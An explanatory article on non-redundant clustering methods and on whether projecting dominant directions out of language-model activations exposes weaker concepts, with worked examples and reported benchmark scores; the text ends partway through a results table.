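# Removing dominant directions to find weaker concepts in model activations: what non-redundant clustering predicts and where it fails

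## Activations, directions and dominant structure

Most clustering algorithms return a single way of sorting data into groups of similar items, but many data sets can be grouped in more than one way. Non-redundant clustering is the search for several such groupings. In *Non-Redundant Multi-View Clustering Via Orthogonalization*, Cui, Fern and Dy (2007) found that 640 photographs of 20 people grouped first by person, and by pose only after they had subtracted the information that distinguished the people. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often do something similar, subtracting the strongest patterns from a network's internal numbers in the hope of revealing weaker ones. Whether this works as it did for the photographs depends on how a language model stores information and on what "strongest" means.

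### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, which every layer of the network then revises. The list at one layer, for one token or text, is called an activation. It is a vector x with d coordinates, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The activations for many texts form a cloud of points in d-dimensional space. Photographs stored as pixel values also form a cloud of points, so the same clustering algorithms apply to both.

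In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, layers pass information to each other through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer reads from the stream through a linear map and writes to it by adding a vector, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because layers write by addition, subtraction is a natural way to remove something. The stream's coordinate axes have no special role. If we rotated the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave as before, leaving aside a normalisation step. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are unit vectors that may point anywhere, more often than in single coordinates.

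### Concepts as directions

A concept, in what follows, is a property of the input that the activations may encode, such as its topic, its language or whether it is true. A concept is linearly encoded if one can read its value along a single direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, state the linear representation hypothesis as

x ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

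where wⱼ is the direction of concept j and cⱼ is the concept's value for this input. The evidence favours a weak version, on which some concepts have this form, over a strong version on which all do. Days of the week and months of the year, for example, lie around circles in two-dimensional subspaces of some models. Subtracting one direction from such a circle would flatten it onto a line and leave half of the structure behind.

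A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more than d concepts by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. One of its networks arranged five concepts as a pentagon in a plane. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up part of every overlapping concept present in the same input.

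Shi and colleagues work through a case with three directions in a plane, 120° apart, so that the inner product of any two is −½. If only the first concept is present, with value t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A network can then recover the concept exactly by applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If all three concepts are present with equal values, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero. An input with none of the concepts also has zero activation, so no method can distinguish the two inputs from their activations. Superposition therefore loses little information when concepts rarely occur together, but much more when they often do.

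### Variance, principal components and k-means

Let x̄ be the mean of the activations. The variance share of a direction v is the part of the total spread that lies along it:

share(v) = average of (v·(x − x̄))² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

The first principal component, PC1, is the direction with the largest share of the variance. PC2 has the largest share among directions perpendicular to PC1, and so on down to the last dimension. A direction with a large share is dominant. The shares are more uneven in some models than in others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines ten language models and reports that PC1 alone holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers, because of a few extremely large values known as massive activations.

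The standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the points into k clusters C₁, …, Cₖ with means μ₁, …, μₖ. It alternates between assigning every point to its nearest mean and recomputing the means, which drives down the sum of squared errors:

SSE = Σⱼ Σ_{x in Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

k-means minimises squared distances, which add up over perpendicular directions, so the direction with the largest spread has the most influence on the clusters. For example, four equally large groups of points might lie at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), where one concept sets the first coordinate and an unrelated concept sets the second. The first axis holds 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance. With k = 2, splitting by the first coordinate leaves a squared error of 1 per point and splitting by the second leaves 9, so the best solution splits the points by the dominant concept. If every first coordinate is set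 to zero, only two distinct points remain, (0, 1) and (0, −1), and k-means splits them by the weaker concept. Removing dominant directions is meant to expose weaker concepts in this way, and this example is the most favourable case.

### Projecting a direction out

Setting a coordinate to zero works when the unwanted direction lies along an axis. In general one puts the unwanted directions into the columns of a matrix A and computes, as Cui and colleagues do after centring the data,

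x′ = (I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ)x

Here Aᵀx measures how far x extends along each column, (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for columns that overlap or do not have length one, and the leading A turns the result back into a vector, which the formula subtracts from x. The operation is called projecting out, and the data that it leaves are the remainder. (The columns must be linearly independent, or the inverse does not exist.)

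For a two-dimensional example, let x = (3, 4) and let A have the single column (2, 1). Then Aᵀx = 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 and AᵀA = 2² + 1² = 5. The coefficient is 10/5 = 2, the component to subtract is 2·(2, 1) = (4, 2), and the remainder is x′ = (−1, 2). The remainder's inner product with (2, 1) is zero, so applying the formula again changes nothing. The squared length of x splits into 25 = 20 + 5, so the projection removes four fifths of it. The point (5, 5) also maps to (−1, 2), because it differs from (3, 4) only along (2, 1). Projecting out (2, 1) removes all differences along that direction, whichever concept they came from.

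The method works well on the face photographs if person and pose occupy roughly perpendicular parts of pixel space. There is some evidence that language models also have such parts. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) argue that concepts which exclude each other can share directions with little harm (the subject of a sentence cannot be both Alice and Bob), while concepts that occur together push a network towards perpendicular directions. They trained a toy network with 12 dimensions to store two groups of 20 mutually exclusive features. After training, features overlapped within their own group and were perpendicular to every feature in the other group.

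For real models, Huang and Hahn's method rotates the activation space, divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, and trains the rotation so that each point lies close to its nearest neighbour within every block. It uses no labels. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, where researchers already knew the circuits for certain tasks. They replaced the contents of one block with values from a different input and measured how concentrated the effect on the output was in a few blocks. On an index where zero means an even spread, their blocks averaged 0.71 over five tests. Blocks built from principal components scored 0.38 at best, and random blocks scored 0.21. In models with about 2 billion parameters, they also found separate subspaces for knowledge taken from the prompt and knowledge stored in training. So language models seem to have separable parts, and principal components do not locate those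 parts well.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a concept from activations. A linear probe uses one direction and a threshold. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in a readable form, but the model may not use it. In a chess study that Shi and colleagues review, probes scored 0.89 on castling rights in a network with random weights, because castling rights correlate with the move number. A linear probe can also do poorly on a concept that the activations encode. When two independent yes-or-no concepts share one dimension with opposite signs, a linear readout recovers at most half the variance of either. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly if the concepts are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

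A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions called features from activations without labels. It converts an activation x into a long list z of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c, where the columns of D are the features and c is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while limiting how many coefficients may be nonzero. Delisle and Tan, for example, use four times as many features as dimensions and allow 64 nonzero coefficients per activation. The extra features are useful because a model in superposition has more concepts than the d directions that principal component analysis can return. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation. Larger errors in activation space count more, so the score mainly reflects how well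 the SAE rebuilds the dominant directions.

### High variance, importance and interest

A direction's share of the variance depends only on the activations. Its importance to the model is causal, and is measured by changing the activation along that direction and observing the output. Its interest depends on who is studying it. In an example from Cui and colleagues, physicians and insurers may want different groupings of the same medical records. A direction can rank high on any one of these without ranking high on the other two, and people who argue for removing dominant directions often conflate them.

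A direction can have high variance in a model's activations but little effect on its output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) introduced SAEs trained to reproduce the model's output instead of its activations. According to Shi and colleagues, at one site in the model under study, an ordinary SAE had 593 features in a cluster around the direction of highest variance, while an output-trained one had two. Replacing the activation's component along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed what the model wrote, at least after the first token.

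A component with little variance can also have a large effect on a model's output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents work in which Anthropic researchers computed, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the direction that most raises the chance of the model producing that word. They then took vectors for whole concepts from prompts asking the model to talk about them, and approximated each vector with the 16 best-fitting word directions. According to Shi and colleagues, this approximation held only 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance. Yet swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector. The choice of 16 was somewhat arbitrary, and a different number would change the variance figure, but the gap between 59% and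 5% is large enough to allow for that.

### Why simple concepts take up more variance

These cases leave open whether a concept's variance tracks its importance in ordinary cases. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, set up an experiment where it should. They trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about strings of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new data, and they used the same kind of linear readout from the last hidden layer for each answer, so the two concepts had equal roles in that layer. To measure a concept's variance, the researchers predicted the activations from the concept's value and recorded the share of the total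 variance that the prediction explained.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment in which a network learned an easy concept that explained over 50% of the variance in its activations and a hard one that explained about 5%. The easy concept's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, while the network was learning the hard one. This imbalance had little to do with how much the network used each concept. Adding a suitable vector to the activations flipped the network's answer about either concept without changing its answer about the other, and a smaller vector was enough to flip the answer about the hard concept.

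The gap comes partly from the order of learning. Networks learn simple concepts early, and concepts learned early account for more of the variance in the activations. Training on the hard concept first narrowed the gap. The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a complex concept in many ways. It can build an odd-or-even test from several different intermediate patterns, for example, which spreads the concept's variance over many directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard concept first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap vanished.

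With one easy concept present, PC1 and PC2 both grouped the data by that concept, and the hard concept first appeared in PC3. Each additional easy concept pushed the hard one down by one component. When the researchers kept only the top two components, the easy answers were perfectly preserved but the hard ones fell to chance, and recovering them took at least four components. Dropping components from the top down hurt the easy answers first. In these networks, removing dominant directions therefore leaves a real and useful concept behind.

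The bias towards simple concepts is common but not universal. Transformers trained on letter sequences also devote more variance to simple concepts, and to those they must output early. In the small networks, a concept present in 10% of the data accounted for less variance than an equally hard one present in half. But ResNets, a type of image network, devoted most variance to shape in pictures of single objects, though colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, devoted slightly more variance to the hard concept.

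Directions with low variance aren't necessarily important either. Lampinen and colleagues warn in the later paper against simply ignoring variance, since many components of an activation are noise. Their own network has 64 units in its last hidden layer but only two outputs, so only two directions in that layer can affect the answers. Removing the top components exposes the hard concept, but it also leaves dozens of directions that have no effect on the answers.

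## Projecting out one clustering to find the next

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, whether or not the points form clusters along them. Cui and colleagues instead cluster the points first, then remove the directions along which those clusters differ. They cluster what remains, and can repeat the process to look for further clusterings. Their two algorithms differ in what they remove from each point.

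### The two algorithms

Both algorithms start by centring the data, so that the overall mean is zero. Each round then has three steps:

1. Cluster the current data into k groups. Cui and colleagues usually kept enough principal components to hold at least 90% of the variance and ran k-means on those. They chose k separately for each round.
2. Compute the mean μⱼ of every cluster in the full space.
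3. Project the means out of the data and return to step 1 with the remainder.

Method 1, which they call orthogonal clustering, uses only the mean of a point's own cluster. A point x in cluster j becomes

x′ = x − μⱼ(μⱼ·x)/(μⱼ·μⱼ)

so points in different clusters lose different directions. Method 2, clustering in orthogonal subspaces, removes the same subspace from every point. It runs principal component analysis on the k means, puts the k − 1 leading directions into the columns of a matrix A, and projects them out of every point. There are only k − 1 directions to remove because the data are centred. The means, weighted by cluster size, add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others.

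With k = 2, the two methods do the same thing because both means lie on one line through the origin. For the four groups at (±3, ±1) from the earlier example, the first-round means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so both methods delete the first coordinate and leave the weaker concept for the second round.

With three or more clusters, the two methods give different results, and either can remove too much. Suppose three equal groups sit at −4, 0 and 4 on the first axis, and a weaker yes-or-no concept sets the second coordinate to 1 or −1. The middle group's mean should be at the origin, but chance imbalances will put it slightly off, say at (0, 0.1). Method 1 then removes the middle group's second coordinate, which erases the weaker concept for a third of the data. Method 2 looks for two directions and finds them because the means are not exactly on a line, so it removes both coordinates. Removing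 the first axis alone would have been enough, but neither method checks how many directions are needed to separate the clusters.

With both methods, every old cluster has a mean of zero in the remainder. The old clustering therefore explains none of the remaining variance, and k-means cannot reduce its error by repeating it. The next clustering will differ from the last one even if the data contain no second view, so a new grouping alone is not evidence of new structure.

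### Stopping when little squared error is left

Cui and colleagues repeat the cycle until they have as many views as they want or the sum of squared errors is very small. For method 1 this is the usual k-means error, and for method 2 it is the squared distance from the points to their projections onto A. A small error means the views found so far account for nearly all the spread in the data. The paper gives no threshold for "very small".

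This rule measures leftover variance, not leftover structure. In a test on points in a plane, the error was zero from the second round on, and Cui and colleagues took this to mean that two views had covered the data completely. But with k = 2 each round deletes one dimension, so two rounds will remove all the variance from any two-dimensional data set, even one with no clusters.

In many dimensions the rule can fail in the opposite way, by letting the search continue too long. The face data contain 624 usable images of 960 pixels each, so they span at most 623 dimensions after centring. Cui and colleagues used 20 clusters in the first round and four in each later round. With those settings, method 2 removes 19 dimensions in the first round and three in each later round. It would need about 200 more rounds to bring the error to exactly zero, and most of them would presumably cluster noise.

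*Learning multiple nonredundant clusterings* (2010), a journal article by the same researchers, adds automatic ways to choose the number of clusters and a study of stopping criteria. Leiber's Python implementation of both methods, *Source code for clustpy.alternative.orth*, omits the error rule. The user supplies a list with one cluster count per round, and the program stops at the end of the list. A 2012 tutorial by Müller, Günnemann and colleagues, *Discovering Multiple Clustering Solutions*, lists the number of clusterings as one of the field's main challenges.

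### Made-up data, faces and machine sounds

The first test used four groups of 125 points in a plane, with k = 2. Both methods split the groups one way and then the other, without error.

A second data set had 500 points in four dimensions. The first two coordinates contained three round clusters, and the last two contained three others, assigned independently. Both methods recovered the clusters in the last two coordinates in round one and those in the first two in round two, again without error. The order follows from the variance, since the published cluster means imply that differences between clusters contribute about 83 units of variance in the last two coordinates and 36 in the first two. This is close to the easiest possible case, because the views share no coordinates and a point's cluster in one view is nearly independent of its cluster in the other.

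On the face photographs, the first round separated people unevenly. Seven of the 20 clusters contained only one person, but in the worst cluster the most common person made up 25% of the images. In the second round, the most common pose made up 90%, 67%, 51% and 42% of the images in the four clusters. Chance would give about 25%, since the four poses were equally common. The second round therefore clearly found pose, though two of the clusters are rather mixed. The choice of 20 clusters and then four relied on knowing how many people and poses to expect.

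Cui and colleagues did not report how well clustering alone would have found the poses. Niu, Dy and Jordan later made that comparison in *Multiple Non-Redundant Spectral Clustering Views* (2010), while testing their own method, which penalises dependence between views. They scored clusterings by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when a clustering gives no information about the true labels and 1 when it matches them perfectly. The table gives their averages over ten runs.

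| Data | Grouping | k-means alone | With projecting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Person | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Faces | Pose | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Machine sounds | Motor or not | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Machine sounds | Fan or not | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Machine sounds | Pump or not | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Web pages | Page type | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Web pages | University | 0.10 | 0.43 |

Projecting out helps most with the groupings that k-means misses, as the machine sounds show best. Each of the 280 recordings contains a motor, a fan, a pump or some mixture of them, and a single split into two clusters can match the presence or absence of only one machine well. Sounds from different machines also add together, so subtraction probably suits them. The gain for pose is much smaller.

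Niu and colleagues also built a data set whose two views contained irregularly shaped clusters. Projecting out scored 0.02 and 0.07 on this data set, about the same as k-means alone. k-means splits data into compact, rounded groups, and if it gets the first view wrong, the next step projects out the wrong directions.

### Digits, newsgroups and web pages

The remaining experiments of Cui and colleagues are less clearly successful. They clustered 5,620 images of handwritten digits into three groups in each of three rounds. The first round put most images of 0, 4 and 6 in one cluster, 1, 7 and 8 in another, and 2, 3, 5 and 9 in the third. The later rounds grouped the digits differently. They point out that the second round isolated the digit 4 and the third isolated 5, neither of which the first round had captured well.

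Their counts support only half of this. In the second round, 81% of the 4s landed in one cluster, but they made up only 48% of it, and 1s made up over a quarter. In the third round, 95% of the 5s landed in one cluster and made up 49% of it. By then, the two methods also start to give different groupings. Method 1 puts 71% of the 2s in the cluster that holds most of the 7s, while method 2 puts 94% of the 2s with the 0s. Projecting out ensures that the later groupings differ from the first, but no outside label, such as the writer or the kind of stroke, shows that they correspond to anything.

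The researchers did have labels for the newsgroup articles. They represented each of 1,700 articles from 17 discussion groups by its counts of 500 words. Since ordinary k-means did badly on text, they used a version that compares the directions of the word-count vectors instead of the distances between them. With k = 3, the first round put most computing and recreation articles in one cluster and most science and debate articles in another, while the third was mixed. With k = 4, the second round roughly separated all four categories. Matching each cluster to one category labels 61% of the articles correctly, compared with 29% for always guessing computing, the largest category.

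That is a real signal, but the second grouping is largely a finer version of the first. It splits computing from recreation and science from debate, whereas a new view should cut across the old one. Cui and colleagues distinguish their aim from hierarchical clustering, which only changes how fine the groups are. They report that the computer graphics group joined the debate groups in the third round, but most of its articles split almost evenly among three clusters, with 33 in the debate cluster, 32 in the recreation cluster and 29 in another. The remaining 6 were in the last cluster.

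Each of the 1,041 web pages was labeled by university (one of four) and by type (course, faculty, project or student). Cui and colleagues report that the first round mostly found the page types and the second found the universities. If each second-round cluster is matched to a different university, 460 pages (44%) get the right label. Always guessing the largest university would get 30% right. One of the four clusters, with almost a third of the pages, contains 86, 87, 77 and 86 pages from the four universities, so it gives almost no information about which university a page belongs to.

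On the scale Niu and colleagues used, these counts come to about 0.12 for the universities and 0.24 for the page types in the first round. They got 0.43 and 0.53 when they ran the method on pages from the same collection. Differences in preparing the text or in the clustering step might explain the gap. A second view this weak would be hard to recognise without labels.

### Views that are not independent

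Cui and colleagues state the main condition, which is that the method works better the more independent the important partitions are. The face data meet this condition by design, because each person was photographed in every combination of pose, expression and sunglasses, so knowing who is in a picture doesn't help predict the pose.

Dang and Bailey (2013), in *A framework to uncover multiple alternative clusterings*, tested what happens when the condition fails. They first placed eight groups of points at the corners of a cube, which can be halved in three perpendicular ways. Method 1 scored 0.92 and method 2 scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect. They then placed six groups around a ring in a plane and had the methods look for three ways to halve the ring. The scores fell to 0.76 and 0.74.

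The drop comes from the geometry of the groups. If they are evenly spaced, the three natural cuts lie 60° apart. Projecting out the direction of the first cut leaves only the perpendicular direction. Two of the six groups fall in the middle of the remaining line, so the next cut has to go through them. The other two natural cuts are as good as the first in the original data, but the projection preserves neither of them fully.

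Dang and Bailey also ran both methods on photographs of three people. Given the true identities as the first clustering, the methods scored 0.68 and 0.67 on pose. They scored 0.87 and 0.84 on identity when given the poses instead. Ordinary clustering, with nothing removed, scored above 0.5 on pose in only one of many runs, which reached 0.64. Removing identity therefore made pose much easier to find reliably, though the best score was only slightly higher than the lucky run's.

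### Reshaping the data instead of deleting a subspace

Projecting out a direction sets the spread along it to zero. A milder option is to shrink the directions that separate the known clusters and stretch the others. *Finding Alternative Clusterings Using Constraints* (Davidson and Qi, 2008) gives the example of an analyst who clusters loan applications to find bad loans and gets groups that follow race. The analyst wants a different grouping, but not necessarily one that ignores every feature related to the first.

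Their method turns the known clustering into a list of pairs, marking which points belong together and which do not. An existing algorithm learns a matrix D from this list that pulls the first kind of pair together and pushes the second kind apart. Davidson and Qi then factor the matrix as D = HSA, where A and H realign the axes and S stretches or compresses the data along each one. They replace S with its inverse and transform the data with

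D′ = HS⁻¹A

D′ is the inverse of D, so it shrinks the data by a factor of 3 wherever D stretched them by that much. In one of the paper's examples, D stretches the first axis by 3 and compresses the second to a third. The inverse moves the four groups at (±3, ±1) to (±1, ±3). The weaker concept's share of the variance rises from 10% to 90%, and k-means now splits the points by that concept.

Davidson and Qi argue that projecting out is unsuitable for data with few dimensions, and show it sending every point to the origin. That demonstration isn't quite fair, because they put the whole matrix D into the projection formula, whereas Cui and colleagues would put in a single direction. Both of Cui and colleagues' methods handled four groups in a plane without error. But the objection holds when there are more clusters than dimensions. For example, Davidson and Qi sorted households from a simulated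 pandemic in Portland, Oregon, into 25 clusters using 10 attributes, so Method 2 would have to remove 24 directions from a 10-dimensional space.

They also compared the approaches on four small standard data sets. All the approaches found clusterings about equally different from the given one, but reshaping produced tighter clusters on all four data sets, measured by squared error in the original space. On the Glass data, for example, the error was 505 after reshaping, 721 for method 1 and 801 for method 2.

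Because reshaping deletes nothing, the old clustering can come back. In the four-group example, a second inversion moves the points from (±1, ±3) back to (±3, ±1), and the third clustering repeats the first. Dang and Bailey saw this on recordings of pen strokes, where Davidson and Qi's method gave a third clustering whose normalised mutual information with the first was 0.83.

Dang and Bailey report a similar relapse, at 0.74, for both of Cui and colleagues' methods. This is more surprising because they used two clusters, in which case the projections accumulate and keep the first clustering's means at zero. Two differences in set-up might explain it. Dang and Bailey describe the methods as taking only the latest clustering into account, whereas Cui and colleagues' pseudo-code and Leiber's program both project the already projected data. Dang and Bailey also replaced k-means with a mixture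 of Gaussians, which can tell two clusters apart by their shapes even when their means coincide.

### What the adjustable trade-off buys

Qi and Davidson (2009), in *A Principled and Flexible Framework for Finding Alternative Clusterings*, pose the reshaping as an optimisation problem. They look for the transformation that changes the distribution of the data least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, while bringing points close enough to the means of clusters they do not belong to. The solution has a closed form. For each point x and each cluster j that does not contain it, take the matrix (x − μⱼ)(x − μⱼ)ᵀ. Sum these over the clusters, average over the points, and call the result V. The transformed data are

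x′ = V^(−a/4) x

where a sets the strength of the change, and a = 2 gives the basic method. Directions in which points lie far from the other clusters' means have large entries in V, and so shrink the most.

For the four groups split by their first coordinate, V is diagonal with entries 36 and 1. At a = 2, the first coordinate shrinks by a factor of 6, the points move to (±0.5, ±1), and the weaker concept has 80% of the variance. At a = 1, the points move to about (±1.22, ±1), and the original concept still has 60% of the variance. The two concepts have equal variance at about a = 1.23. As a grows further, the first coordinate approaches zero, as it would if it were projected out.

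A larger a should therefore give a clustering that differs more from the old one but fits the original data less well. Qi and Davidson measured the similarity of two clusterings with the Jaccard index, which is the number of pairs of points that both clusterings put in the same cluster, divided by the number that at least one of them does. Raising a from 1.25 to 2 on the Glass data lowered the index from 0.29 to 0.20 and doubled the squared error from 407 to 822. On the Vehicle data, the index fell from 0.22 to 0.16 and the error more than tripled. On the Ionosphere data, the error rose by 15% but the index did not fall.

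The same framework lets a user keep part of the old clustering. In each of three data sets, Qi and Davidson chose the largest cluster and changed the constraint so that its points would stay close to their own mean. Between 73% and 99% of those points stayed together in the new clustering. Projecting out can't do this, because it removes the differences between all the clusters at once.

Reshaping can amplify noise, a problem that doesn't show up in these small data sets. Suppose the four groups also had a third coordinate containing only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The corresponding entry of V would be 0.01, so at a = 2 the method would stretch the noise tenfold, giving it as much spread as the weaker concept. Projecting out would leave the noise's standard deviation at 0.1. With hundreds of such coordinates, the stretched noise could make the weaker concept hard to find.

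Qi and Davidson's most readable results avoid this problem because they come from image segmentation, where each pixel is a data point and the method reshapes only its three colour values. In one image, a pattern of red, green and blue butterflies by M. C. Escher, the original clustering separated the blue butterflies from the rest, and the alternative separated the red ones. On whole face images, with 960 pixels and only 624 examples, V has no inverse, so the formula can be applied only after reducing the number of dimensions.

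## Finding several clusterings at once

Removing one clustering to find the next makes each result depend on the ones before it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) raise this problem in *Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings* for two methods that find clusterings one after another, and say it led other researchers to search for all the views together.

A small error in the first clustering can make the second round find the dominant concept again. In the earlier example of four groups at (±3, ±1), misplaced points can tilt the removed direction away from the first axis. At a tilt of 18.4°, the two concepts have equal variance in the remainder, and at larger tilts the second round finds the dominant concept. The tangent of this critical angle is the weaker concept's spread divided by the dominant concept's spread. If the dominant concept spreads the points 100 times as far as the weaker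 one, the critical tilt is about 0.6°.

Perfect removal doesn't guarantee a new view either. Suppose half the points lie at (−3, 0), a quarter at (3, 1) and a quarter at (3, −1). The first round splits them by the first coordinate, and projecting that out leaves points at 0, 1 and −1. Three clusters fit this remainder exactly, but the points at 0 are exactly the old left group, so the new clustering completely determines the old one. The two views are strongly dependent even though they lie in perpendicular directions and are uncorrelated. The methods below differ in how they treat this example.

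### Counting the information a clustering adds

Gondek and Hofmann's conditional information bottleneck, from 2004, defines novelty without any geometry. Let Z be the known clustering, Y the features of interest and C the new clustering. The method looks for the C that maximises

I(C; Y | Z)

which is the number of bits that C gives about Y to someone who already knows Z. It also limits how much C may reveal about individual items, so that the groups stay coarse.

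In the example with four groups at (±3, ±1), Z is the split by the first coordinate and Y is a point's location. Repeating Z scores 0 bits, while splitting by the second coordinate scores 1 bit. In the three-point example, the three-way clustering contains 1.5 bits, but only 0.5 bits are new.

The measure also handles views that are partly dependent. In Dang and Bailey's ring of six groups, projecting out the first cut made the second cut split two groups down the middle. If Y is the group a point belongs to, the second cut scores 0.67 bits, while a natural cut at 60° to the first scores 0.92 bits. The conditional bottleneck would therefore select the natural cut, even though it overlaps with the first.

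The method requires estimating the joint distribution of the variables, as Wu, Ioannidis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Iterative Spectral Method for Alternative Clustering*. This is hard for continuous data with many dimensions. The method also takes Z as given, so any mistakes in Z carry over.

### Penalising dependence between views

Niu and colleagues avoid both problems by learning all the views together and measuring their dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC compares similarities between pairs of points. One computes how similar every pair is in one view and stores the results in a matrix K₁, then does the same for the other view to get K₂. With n points,

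HSIC = tr(K₁HK₂H) ÷ (n − 1)²

where H is a matrix that subtracts the row and column means, and tr adds up the diagonal. The result is large if pairs that are similar in one view also tend to be similar in the other. Niu and colleagues mostly use a Gaussian similarity, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart.

The sum is easy to do by hand with a cruder similarity, which is 1 if two points have the same value on a coordinate and 0 otherwise. Suppose we draw four points from the three-point example: two at (−3, 0), one at (3, 1) and one at (3, −1). The correlation between their coordinates is zero, but HSIC is 1/3. For one point at each of (±3, ±1), where the coordinates are independent, HSIC is 0. Comparing the first coordinate with itself, which is full repetition, gives 4/9, so the three-point example is much closer to full repetition than to independence.

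Each view q has its own subspace, given by a matrix W_q. The method maximises

Σ_q tr(U_qᵀ D_q^(−1/2) K_q D_q^(−1/2) U_q) − λ Σ_{q≠r} HSIC(W_qᵀx, W_rᵀx)

The first sum measures how well the points separate into groups within each subspace. K_q contains the similarities between points in the subspace, D_q contains the row totals of K_q, and U_q is a relaxed form of cluster membership. This is the objective of spectral clustering, which links similar points in a network and cuts it where the links are weak, so it can find curved clusters that k-means would split. The second sum penalises dependence between views, and λ sets the balance between the two sums. Without the penalty, the views can repeat each other. The clustering term is also needed because independent subspaces may contain no clusters. The objective does not require the subspaces of different views to be perpendicular.

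On the face photographs, this method scored 0.79 for person and 0.42 for pose, while projecting out scored 0.67 and 0.37. On the web pages, it scored 0.81 for university, against 0.43 for projecting out. The university view was easy to recognise because its five most heavily weighted words were Cornell, Texas, Wisconsin, Madison and Washington. On the irregularly shaped clusters, where projecting out had failed almost completely, this method scored 0.90 and 0.93.

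Searching for the views together accounts for only part of the gain. Niu and colleagues also tested decorrelated k-means, an earlier method that learns two clusterings together but penalises only linear correlation. It scored 0.70 and 0.40 on the faces, 0.48 on the universities, and close to zero on the irregular clusters. Allowing curved clusters and measuring non-linear dependence seem to matter more than searching for the views together instead of one after another.

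The objective has many local optima and is slow to optimise. Wu and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for a related objective, which uses HSIC to find an alternative to one given clustering, took about 46 hours on 624 face images. Their algorithm was up to 100,000 times faster.

### Rotating the space and dividing it up

Mautz, Ye and colleagues (2018) return to k-means and perpendicular subspaces, but fit all the subspaces together. Their algorithm, Nr-Kmeans, rotates the data, divides the rotated coordinates among several subspaces, and runs k-means in each. It minimises the total squared error

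Σ_s Σ_x ‖x⁽ˢ⁾ − μ⁽ˢ⁾(x)‖²

where x⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the rotated point that lies in subspace s and μ⁽ˢ⁾(x) is the mean of its cluster there. An optional noise space has a single cluster, and takes the directions in which the data have no groups.

Nr-Kmeans in effect assigns each direction to the view that explains it best. This solves the problem with the three groups at −4, 0 and 4 on the first axis, where clustering in orthogonal subspaces also removed the second coordinate and the weaker concept with it. The three-way clustering hardly reduces the error along the second coordinate, while a split by the weaker concept reduces it to zero, so Nr-Kmeans assigns that coordinate to the weaker concept's view.

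Choosing which directions belong in the noise space is harder. Adding clusters never increases the squared error, so a direction of pure noise usually fits slightly better in a view with clusters than in the noise space. The ClustPy implementation has a threshold for ignoring very small improvements, and can also use description length (explained below) to choose the noise directions.

Nr-Kmeans does not penalise dependence between clusterings. In the three-point example, it can reach zero error with two clusters along one axis and three along the other, so it can return the same redundant pair of clusterings as projecting out.

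### Learning the space as well

All these methods work in a fixed space, and raw pixels are often a poor one. Miklautz, Mautz and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Embedded Non-Redundant Clustering*, add an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Their method, ENRC, first trains the autoencoder alone and then looks for several clusterings among the compressed vectors. Each dimension has a weight for every view, and its weights add up to one, so views can share a dimension. Training then adjusts the weights, the rotation and the autoencoder together to reduce

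L = L_comp + λL_rec

L_comp is the weighted squared distance from the points to their cluster means, averaged within clusters and over the views. L_rec is the error in the rebuilt images. Without L_rec, the network could reduce L_comp to zero by mapping every image to the same point.

The researchers compared ENRC with older methods on the compressed vectors from ten autoencoders, and gave each method the number of views and clusters to find. The table shows the average normalised mutual information with the true labels.

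| Data | Grouping | Orthogonal clustering | Clustering in orthogonal subspaces | Niu and colleagues | Nr-Kmeans | ENRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects | Colour | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Rendered objects | Material | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rendered objects | Shape | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of digits | Left digit | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
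| Pairs of digits | Right digit | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

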